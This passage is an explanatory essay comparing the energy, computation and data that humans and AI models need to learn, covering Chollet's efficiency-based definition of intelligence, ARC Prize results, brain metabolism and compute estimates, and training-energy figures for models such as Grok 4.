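# Energy and Sample Efficiency Parity with Humans as an Indicator of General Intelligence

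## What does it mean for an AI to learn as cheaply as a person?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. In that time, a person hears and reads a few hundred million words and grows into a generally capable adult. Training a leading AI model takes tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) and many gigawatt-hours of electricity. One gigawatt-hour is nearly 300 times what the brain uses in those twenty years.

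An AI system would reach efficiency parity if it matched a person's level of skill while using no more energy, or no more data, than the person did. Some people care about this because they think learning efficiently is part of intelligence. On this view, a machine that needs a large share of the internet to learn to talk still lacks something a four-year-old has. Forecasters care because they want to know when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and the amounts of energy and data people use look like one of the few fixed reference points available.

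### Four comparisons

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets those values. In the first and largest stage, a language model predicts the next token of a text (a token averages about three quarters of an English word), and an automatic procedure works out how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to improve later predictions. Running the model means using it after training to answer questions or do other work, while its parameters stay fixed. Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on a computer, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. Figures for brains and machines differ so much that people tend to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

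Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Two learners can only be compared at the same level. A beginner who gives up after one piano lesson has used very little practice, but that doesn't make them an efficient learner.

Parity can then mean four different things, depending on which cost one counts and when.

| Comparison | What to count for a person | What to count for an AI model |
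|---|---|---|
| Training energy | Energy that goes into raising the person to competence | Electricity that goes into producing the trained model |
| Running energy | Energy the person uses on one piece of work | Electricity the model uses on the same work |
| Lifetime data | Everything the person has taken in since birth | The whole training set |
| Practice on a new task | Examples, attempts or actions the person needs to learn one unfamiliar task | The same, after training has finished |

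Suppose a host teaches a guest a card game with odd house rules and pastes the same rules into a chatbot. Both may play a sensible hand after one reading, in which case the chatbot needed no more practice than the guest to learn the new task. But the chatbot was trained on tens of trillions of tokens, while the guest has encountered only a few hundred million words in her life. Comparing the energy they use to play would require measuring the data centre's electricity use and estimating the energy used by the guest's brain over the same hand.

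An AI has come close to needing as little practice as a person on new tasks. ARC Prize (2026), a foundation that publishes tests of reasoning on novel puzzles, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games. This result doesn't count the data used to train the model.

### Why efficiency might be part of intelligence

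The best-known argument comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). AI researchers had long judged their systems by skill at particular tasks, such as chess. Chollet pointed out that a system can get its skill from knowledge its designers put in by hand or from unlimited practice, neither of which has much to do with intelligence. With enough of either, developers can give a system whatever level of skill they like.

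Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table. A programmer samples a vast number of situations from a video game and stores each one with a good response. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its response. With enough samples, the program would beat the game but could do nothing else. Chollet put a real system, OpenAI Five, in the same family. It learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well short of champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

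Chollet argues that skill at chess impresses us in a person because nobody is born knowing the game. A strong human player must have learned it with general abilities that could also have been used to learn many other things, so the skill is good evidence of those abilities. This inference depends on what we know about how people acquire skills, and it fails for a machine that acquired them some other way.

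From this Chollet drew a definition. A system is intelligent to the degree that it picks up new skills efficiently across a chosen scope of tasks, once one allows for its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Priors are what the learner already has before it meets the task. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in while practising. Generalization difficulty is how far the situations in the final test go beyond what practice covered. Schematically, each task contributes

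value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in scope. Chollet also weights each possible course of practice by its probability, so a learner that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets a lower score.

Chollet measured the terms relative to the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task at the required level. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long and two learners each start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2. The practice examples supply another 400 bits. A learner must work out the remaining 400 by going beyond the examples, so the generalization difficulty is 0.4. A learner that absorbs the examples the first time it sees them has an experience of 0.4, and its ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. A slower learner that must go through them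 three times before it learns any of the material has an experience of 1.2, because Chollet counts information again for as long as it remains new to the learner. Its ratio is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.29. The two end up equally skilled, but on this definition the first is more than twice as intelligent, at least on that task.

Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly for a realistic task, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. In practice, the formula is a guide to designing tests. For a fair comparison between a person and a machine, Chollet requires that both can learn the same tasks, that the tester fixes a level of skill both can reach, and that both start from similar priors.

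Of the four comparisons in the table, practice on a new task enters this formula most directly. The formula counts only information that bears on the task, not the total volume of a learner's past data, and Chollet noted that it penalizes a large system full of irrelevant knowledge very little. So a model trained on tens of trillions of tokens does not score badly for that reason alone, and anyone who cites Chollet against models trained on so much data has to show how much of that text helps with the task. The formula also leaves out energy. Chollet listed energy, computation, time and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one could add, and remarked that information efficiency is often a proxy for energy efficiency.

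*AI Learning Efficiency*, an undated and openly polemical web page, makes a blunter form of the argument. A four-year-old who had heard 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day since birth, a figure the writer calls ludicrously high, would have heard only about 105 million words, while language models train on billions. The writer concludes that a system so bad at learning should not be called a general intelligence, and that larger language models will not lead to one. The first conclusion depends on how one defines general intelligence. The comparison with the child does not establish the second, because a system that needs far more data may still reach the same abilities.

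Chollet said he was not claiming to have found the "one true" definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, contains what is probably the most sensible reservation about his definition. One speaker doubts that everything we loosely call intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The dialogue also raises the question of which kind of efficiency Chollet meant.

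### Rival definitions

ARC Prize has adopted Chollet's view in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *ARC-AGI Series* describes AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. By September 2026, ARC Prize's definition required a system to be able to learn "any skill" that people can learn, and to learn it just as efficiently. ARC Prize (2025) also gives a looser definition, under which AGI arrives when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. This version doesn't mention efficiency, so a system could satisfy it very inefficiently.

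The word "any" in the current wording matters because a set of puzzle games tests only a small part of what people can learn. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the foundation's newest test in one software configuration, and that ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI.

Many other definitions leave learning out. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do more or less any cognitive task a human can. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system could meet any of these definitions no matter how much electricity and text it took to train. ARC Prize accepts that automating most valuable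 work is a useful goal but denies that it measures intelligence.

The difference between the two kinds of definition depends on how much of the world's work is new to the worker. If most jobs regularly involve situations that no training set covers, a system that can do them must also learn fairly quickly. If nearly all work closely resembles something in the training data, a system that learns slowly but has a vast memory could do it.

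In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose dropping the term AGI. They sort existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. They require a goal for the field to be feasible, internally consistent and measurable, and find that every definition they examine fails at least one of these tests. Their main objection is that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer program plays far better, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

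Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and data, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Chollet had already largely accepted in 2019 that human abilities are limited, comparing the mind to a body that can climb mountains and swim lakes but would not survive on Venus. He still thought human tasks were the right scope for measuring intelligence, because they are the only ones we know how to assess.

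Goldfeder and colleagues observe that definitions of intelligence based on learning have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, whereas definitions based on performance leave testers with an endless list of things to check. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do and can also fill in where people are incapable. This proposal still measures learning speed but does not treat human level as the end point.

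### What parity could do in a forecast

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, so it doesn't have to learn with as little energy and data as a person. A forecaster who uses parity is treating it as evidence about something else, and can do so in three ways.

One approach is to treat parity as a threshold and forecast when AI will cross it. The forecaster estimates how much data or energy a person needs to learn, plots the falling amount that AI needs, and extends the trend until it reaches the human level. This is appealing because the human level stays fixed, while tests of AI have to be replaced. ARC Prize is on its third test, and a fourth, meant to test invention, is due in early 2027, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. But any uncertainty in the human estimate makes the crossing date uncertain too. If AI's data needs fell tenfold every three years, for example,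 a hundredfold uncertainty about what people need would spread the possible dates over six years. The forecaster also needs a reason to expect the economy to change on that date in particular.

The human level can also serve as proof that a given amount of energy, computation and data is enough for general intelligence. ARC Prize calls the human mind "our only existence proof of general intelligence". Since the brain runs on about 20 watts, some physical process can produce general competence on that much power. Once developers have at least as much computation as a brain and as much data as a childhood, a shortage of either can no longer fully explain a failure, and they must be missing the right method. The proof does not show how long that method will take to find. It also holds only if the count includes everything the brain drew on, including the long evolution that shaped it before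 any child began to learn.

Comparing AI with people can still show how much room for improvement is left. Models train on tens of trillions of tokens, while a person learns from a few hundred million words, a gap of about five orders of magnitude. If each AI worker drew as much power as a brain, a one-gigawatt data centre could power 50 million of them. The human level may not be the limit, either, as Chollet saw no reason in principle to assume that nothing could learn more efficiently than people do. Somebody who defines AGI by learning efficiency will see the gap in training data as a measure of how far off AGI is, while a forecaster may see how much more efficient AI could still become and so expect faster change.

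## How much energy and computation does a human brain use?

The 20-watt figure comes from blood measurements. The brain burns glucose with oxygen, and it stores so little glucose that the blood must supply it continuously. Physiologists can sample blood entering and leaving the head, measure how much oxygen and glucose it has lost, and multiply by the rate of blood flow to find how fast the brain uses them.

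The neuroscientist Louis Sokoloff compiled the standard numbers. *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, gives 3.5 ml of oxygen a minute for every 100 grams of brain in a young adult. A 1,400-gram brain therefore uses 49 ml a minute, almost 20% of what the whole body uses at rest, although the brain makes up about 2% of body weight.

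According to BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain*, each 100 grams of brain takes up 31 micromoles of glucose and 156 micromoles of oxygen a minute. Burning one molecule of glucose completely takes six molecules of oxygen, so that much oxygen can burn only 26 of the 31 micromoles. A mole of glucose releases about 2.8 megajoules when it burns, so the glucose that the brain burns completely supplies about 17 watts. Burning all the glucose it takes up would supply about 20 watts. People quote both figures. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the energy used in thinking, puts the brain at about 17 watts.

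Some estimates are much lower. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates 9.6 watts for the human brain and 4.4 for the cortex, its folded outer layer. The paper starts from the same rate of glucose use but counts only the energy that cells capture in ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. Each glucose molecule yields 32 ATP molecules, each carrying 0.4 electronvolts. That is about 44% of the energy released by burning the glucose, and the rest becomes heat. The larger figure is the right one to compare with AI, because a computer's measured electricity use also includes the energy it loses as heat.

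### Where the energy goes

A neuron at rest keeps sodium ions out and potassium ions in. When it fires, sodium rushes in and an electrical pulse, or spike, runs down a long fibre called the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike releases a chemical, usually glutamate, which opens channels in the receiving neuron and lets in more sodium. Pumps in the cell membranes then push the ions back, which uses most of the energy.

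Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up these energy uses for rodents. Grey matter contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. They estimated that one packet of glutamate takes about 164,000 ATP molecules, mostly for pumping out the ions that it lets into the receiving cell. A spike releases about 2,000 packets, which together with the pulse itself use about 710 million ATP molecules. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that each neuron fires four times a second, and added an allowance for basic upkeep. Their total was in the middle of the range that other researchers had measured directly in rats, which is a good check on a calculation with so many assumed inputs.

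Their breakdown of the total has held up less well. Of the energy used for signalling, they assigned 47% to spikes, 34% to glutamate's effects on receiving neurons, 13% to keeping the cells at their resting voltage and 3% to recycling glutamate. For the spikes, they took the smallest possible inflow of sodium and multiplied it by four. *Synapses* (2022), a review, traces the factor of four to the giant axon of the squid, which conducts less efficiently than vertebrate axons. Later measurements found an inflow only about 25% above the minimum, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025). In the revised budget that Jamadar and colleagues give for grey matter, spikes take only 9%, transmission at synapses 49%, resting voltages 20% and general housekeeping 11%. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, uses only 18% of its energy for signalling.

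Estimates of the energy the brain uses for computation depend on what is counted as computation, rather than as staying alive or sending messages. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, counted only the work a neuron does in combining its inputs. They estimated that this uses 0.2 watts of ATP across the whole cortex, and that long-distance communication uses over 20 times as much. In the 2021 journal version, their estimates were 0.1 watts and 35 times. The halving of the computation estimate shows how much depends on the accounting, but in both versions communication uses far more energy than computation.

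Thinking hard adds little to the brain's total energy use. Researchers measure this by injecting a radioactive compound similar to glucose, which cells take up but cannot fully break down. It collects where cells use the most fuel, and a scanner detects it there. Showing somebody a checkerboard raises glucose use in the visual areas, and complex tasks raise it in more places, while activity in some other regions falls. The neurologist Marcus Raichle noted in *The restless brain* (2015) that a task often adds less than 5% to the brain's energy use, and Jamadar and colleagues also put the increase at about 5%. That is about one watt, so an hour of concentration burns less than one extra kilocalorie.

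Most of the other 19 watts supports upkeep and activity that continues whatever the person is doing, such as consolidating memories. This makes it hard to say how much energy a given mental task uses. Counting only the extra watt gives an estimate 20 times smaller than counting all 20 watts. The full 20 watts seems fairer, because nobody can do the task with only the extra watt, and a brain cannot idle the way a computer can.

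### The energy of raising a person

Children's brains use more energy than adults' brains do. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined brain scans to calculate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At birth, it was equivalent to 53% of the body's resting energy use in boys and 60% in girls. The share peaked in childhood at about 66% in boys and 65% in girls. As a share of a child's total daily energy needs, including movement and growth, the peak was about 43%. Children also gained weight most slowly at the ages when their brains used the most energy, which led Kuzawa and colleagues to suggest that human bodies grow slowly in childhood to free up energy for the brain.

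The brain's energy use peaks at about age five. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound* (Aronoff, Ragin et al., 2022) reports that the earlier study found a maximum of 146 grams of glucose a day for girls and 167 for boys. It also estimates a peak of 143 grams from blood flow to the brain in its own sample of 42 children. This is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of glucose, but the figures agree well. They are equivalent to 26 to 30 watts, about twice the figure for adults in the same line of research. Young children's brains grow many more synapses than they will keep, then remove some in response to experience, and energy use falls as they do so. The brain therefore uses the most energy during some of the years in which a child learns fastest.

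This matters little for the total, though. The estimate of 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) over twenty years is based on the brain using a steady 20 watts. The total would be 5.3 MWh at 30 watts and 2.6 MWh at 15 watts, and the true figure is probably between these.

The choice of what to include matters far more. A brain needs a body, and people in rich countries also need houses, schools, hospitals, roads and farms, all of which use energy.

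| What the count includes | Average power | Energy over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| The brain alone | 20 W | 3.5 MWh |
| The whole body | 100 W | 17.5 MWh |
| All energy used per person in a rich country | 10 kW | 1,750 MWh, or 1.75 gigawatt-hours (GWh) |

The 100 watts for the body is the usual round figure for an adult, and Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* gives the same number. It equals about 2,100 kilocalories a day. This is too high for young children. If a five-year-old's brain uses 26 to 30 watts and that is about 43% of the child's energy needs, the whole body uses only 60 to 70 watts. Active teenagers use more than 100 watts, so the total over twenty years may still be roughly right.

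The 10 kilowatts is roughly the American average, and includes fuel for power stations, factories and vehicles. In much of western Europe, the average is half that or less, which would bring the twenty-year total below 0.9 GWh. Both figures are averages over the whole population. A child is responsible for less driving and flying than an adult, but parents and teachers also use energy to feed and teach the child. Adding a share of their energy to the average would count some of it twice, since the average already includes them.

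The energy it takes to raise a person could be 3.5 MWh or 500 times as much, depending on what is counted. If a company used 35 GWh to train a model, that would equal the energy used over twenty years by 10,000 brains, 2,000 bodies or just 20 Americans. Any of these comparisons can be used, but the AI figure has to cover the equivalent things. The electricity that the chips draw corresponds roughly to the brain, and the cooling and other equipment in the data centre to the rest of the body. A comparison that uses the 10-kilowatt figure for a person should also count the energy that went into making the chips, constructing the buildings and supporting the engineers. Comparing a data centre's total electricity use with that of the brain alone makes people look more efficient than they are.

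### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

Physiologists can measure the brain's oxygen use, but nobody can directly measure its computing speed. The most thorough attempt to estimate it is Joseph Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, talked to more than 30 experts. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive.

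Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. This number may be higher than the minimum needed. He did not try to estimate how many FLOP/s the brain "really" performs, because he thought that question had no single clear meaning.

Carlsmith put the most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to imitate the signals that brain cells send to each other. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith thought the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so synapses receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. In a simple model, each spike that arrives at a synapse takes about one FLOP, because the computer only has to add the strength of that connection to a running total for the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allowed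 up to 100 FLOP in case synapses do more than this, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron should fire would take another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

A model also has to capture learning, since synapses change with experience. Carlsmith guessed that the computation this requires fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes are slow. He expected the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical messages and signals from cells other than neurons, to add little because they tend to be slower, less precise in where they act, or less common. Most of the experts who had a view did not think these signals do most of the processing.

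The firing rate is an important input, and many earlier estimates used higher rates than Carlsmith's. The brain's energy supply is a reason to prefer his lower rate. Pumping the ions back after a single spike takes about 2.2 billion ATP molecules in a human cortical neuron, which has more synapses than a rat's. The cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so if they all fired once a second, this would use about 2.7 of the 4.4 watts that the cortex gets from ATP for all its activity. Firing four times a second, the rate that Attwell and Laughlin assumed for rodents, would take more than twice the available power.

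The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already roughly do, and scales up from the computation that job takes. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does would take about 10^9 calculations a second. The rest of the brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times bigger, depending on whether size is measured by weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its output more accurately need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling these up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

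The other candidate is the visual cortex. An image classifier of the time needed about 10^9 FLOP to recognize what was in a picture. People can recognize about ten images a second, so matching that speed would take 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then had to guess how much of the visual cortex does something comparable, and how much more computation the classifier would need to be as good as a person. His middle guesses, 1% and a hundredfold, imply 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high guesses widen the range to 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He called the inputs "very made-up". Language models do much more of what people do, so they might now be a better starting point, but one would still have to guess what fraction of a brain they correspond to.

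The limit method uses physics. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Take a memory that holds one bit, which may be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and reset it to 0. Before the reset it had two possible states, and afterwards it has one, so its entropy has fallen by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Releasing an amount of heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. Therefore

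*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. At that minimum, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The ceiling falls to about 10^21 for FLOP on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10^19 for the way today's chips multiply, which erases hundreds of bits each time. The ceiling does not strictly limit how much computation it would take to match a brain, because the brain does not work by doing FLOP and, in theory, a machine can compute while erasing very little. Carlsmith still thought it unlikely that the brain's abilities need more than the ceiling, mainly because several experts were confident about this and the other methods mostly gave lower numbers.

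Carlsmith gave the communication method the least attention. It estimates the brain's computation from how fast information moves around it, assuming that a well-designed computer balances processing and communication. The AI researcher Paul Christiano loosely estimated that the brain's communication capacity is no better than that of the V100, a chip Nvidia released in 2017, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group, compared the brain with supercomputers on a standard test of communication speed and reached 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

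| Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, from the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 (Moravec's estimate) or 10^16 to 10^20 (neural networks) |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | A ceiling of 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Up to 10^14 (Christiano) or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 (AI Impacts) |

Overall, Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. At the time, a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and did up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so if 10^15 is enough, a small business could already afford a powerful enough computer. He stressed that this did not mean human-level AI was close, because someone still has to develop the software, and training a system takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier from the 2010s used about 10^10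 FLOP to label a picture, but a billion times as many to train. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in twenty years. Forecasters have used this total as one estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from multiplying uncertain quantities. The mechanistic estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10 in the number of synapses, 10 in the firing rate and 100 in the FLOP per spike. The combined uncertainty is a factor of 10,000, even if the basic picture of the brain is right.

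People also disagree about how much computation a single neuron does. In the simplest model, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. But its inputs arrive on branches called dendrites, which can combine signals in more complicated ways before they reach the cell body. David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a large deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of one detailed simulated neuron. Scaling that network's computation up to every neuron in the brain would suggest about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure.

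The result is striking, but it is an estimate of the computation needed to imitate a neuron closely with one particular tool. Most of the detail may not matter for thinking. An accurate physical simulation of a transistor could take a great many FLOP, but in a computer the transistor is only a switch. Carlsmith points out that applying something like the mechanistic method to ordinary computers can lead to overestimates of their speed. Brains are also noisy and redundant, with many neurons carrying similar signals, so modeling each neuron may be unnecessary. And evolution had constraints that engineers don't have, such as having to fit everything into a skull and being unable to start again from scratch. For these reasons Carlsmith thought his mechanistic range was more likely to be too high than too low.

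Estimates of how much the brain computes with the energy it uses depend on what one counts as an operation. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* counts the movement of single protons in the proteins that open and close a neuron's ion channels, and finds that the human cortex does over 10^21 logical operations a second and works at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit. Levy and Calvert count the information in a neuron's output, and find that neurons use about 10^8 times more energy than that minimum. Both could be right about what they measured. But a machine that thinks as well as a person does not need to copy every proton, so the first figure is of very little help in estimating how big a computer it would take.

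Better data is hard to get because neuroscientists can't reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in an animal behaving normally. They also often don't know what task a group of cells is doing, so they can't tell which details matter for that task. Carlsmith therefore relied heavily on expert opinion. He admitted that he had not chosen the experts to be representative, and that those who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

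### Operations per joule

Dividing FLOP/s by watts gives FLOP per joule. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At the same wattage, Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s becomes 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule.

For comparison, Nvidia's B200, which is in many of today's AI data centres, does a little over 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and draws about a kilowatt, or about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. On the central estimate, the brain is about 20 times as efficient as the chip. At the bottom of the range, the chip is about four times as efficient as the brain, and at the top, the brain is about 2,000 times as efficient as the chip. Nvidia's older V100 did about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, so chips have been catching up.

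The choice of machine matters too. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) uses Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which performed 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 megawatts, or 8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. This would put the brain ahead by a factor of about 600. But Frontier's figure includes the power draw of the whole machine, and it is for the 64-bit numbers used in scientific simulations, which are more precise than AI needs. With the same power, the B200 can do about four times as many operations a second on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and many models run well on 4-bit numbers. A figure for FLOP per joule therefore means little unless the precision is also stated, and there is no agreed precision for a synapse.

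A bigger omission is memory. Before a chip can add two numbers, it has to fetch them, which may take far more energy than the addition. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^-15 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. At 20 femtojoules each, a joule is enough for 5 × 10^13 additions, the same as the central figure for the brain. Multiplication takes more energy than addition, so this comparison slightly favors the chip, but it still suggests that the chip's disadvantage is more in moving numbers than in arithmetic. Chips reduce the energy spent on fetching by reusing each number many times, and engineers work hard to arrange calculations so that they can. In the brain, a synapse stores the strength of a connection where it is used, though Levy and Calvert's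 audit shows that the brain also spends most of its energy on communication.

A chip that matches the brain in FLOP/s can still have far less memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses. According to Carlsmith, he did not have that much memory, so he regenerated the simulated brain's wiring at every step. A B200 has about 200 gigabytes, so storing the synapse strengths would take about 50,000 of them, even though a single one exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s. However, an AI system may not need nearly as much memory as the brain to be as capable as a person, just as it may not need as many FLOP.

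A brain's FLOP per joule is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to do to replace it, for each joule the brain uses. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper in a minute uses 1,200 joules of brain energy on one FLOP, while a B200 could do about 10^15 FLOP with the same energy. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* questions whether it makes sense to give a nervous system a speed in FLOP/s at all. Forecasters have little choice but to try if they want to know how much computation might be enough. For energy, they can avoid the conversion by giving a person and a machine the same work and comparing the joules each uses.

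## How much energy do AI systems use, and does it match a person's?

In February 2026, an interviewer in New Delhi asked Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, about AI's electricity use. Altman answered that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", meaning twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, reports that he also cited the 100 billion people who have ever lived, whose learning helped to produce everyone alive now. Altman thought it fairer to compare the energy a person and a trained model each use to answer a question, and said that AI has "probably" already caught up on that measure. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remarks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*.

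Altman made one claim about training energy and another about running energy, and the evidence for the second is much better. For the training claim, a person's energy use over twenty years is about 17.5 MWh if you count food, 3.5 MWh if you count only the brain, and about 1,750 MWh if you count an American's full share of national energy use.

### Training a model

Companies rarely publish the energy they use for training, so outsiders estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the power each one drew, then adding an allowance for the rest of the equipment. Part of that allowance is based on power usage effectiveness, which is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A value of 1.2 means that cooling and power conversion add 20% to the electricity the computers use.

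Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has published each step of its estimate of the energy used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It estimates that training took 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, and chips in training average about three quarters of their maximum, so the chips alone used about 129 GWh. Switches and other hardware roughly double that, and the building's overhead adds another 20%, for a total of about 310 GWh. Most of the uncertainty is in the chip-hours, which Epoch AI had to infer from xAI's vague public statements.

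Training GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model whose successors powered the first ChatGPT, used about 1,287 MWh, according to earlier research cited in *Expert Assessment* (2025). Training Grok 4 used about 240 times as much. For other recent models, figures for computation are easier to find than figures for energy. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs, gives 10^26.7 FLOP for Grok 4 and 10^25.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5. At the same energy per FLOP as Grok 4, GPT-5 would have used about 39 GWh. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI. Extrapolating that trend gives about 600 GWh for a mid-2026 run as long as Grok 4's.

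| Model | Training energy | Brains raised for 20 years | Bodies raised for 20 years | Americans' full energy use for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.3 GWh | 370 | 74 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 (2025), scaled from Grok 4 | 39 GWh | 11,000 | 2,200 | 22 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 310 GWh | 89,000 | 18,000 | 180 |
| Mid-2026 frontier model, extrapolated | 600 GWh | 170,000 | 34,000 | 340 |

Altman mentioned food, so the column for bodies is the relevant test of his claim. Raising a person takes a lot of energy, but training Grok 4 took as much as raising 18,000 people. The ratio is about 37,000 to one when only the chips and the brain are compared. Only GPT-3 used less energy than one person, and only on the broadest count. Even that comparison favours the AI, because the training figures leave out the energy used to make the chips and build the data centre.

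Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three companies that Epoch AI studied, including OpenAI. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. If xAI's share was similar, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh, equal to the energy in the food of about 70,000 people.

Adding all those ancestors to the person's total, as Altman might then propose, would not close the gap. Language models learned from text that people wrote, so a model also depends on those 100 billion lives, and they would have to be added to its total too.

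### Spreading training over many answers

A company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, while every person has to learn from the beginning. Accountants call spreading a one-time cost over everything it pays for amortization. For a model,

energy per answer = running energy + training energy ÷ number of answers

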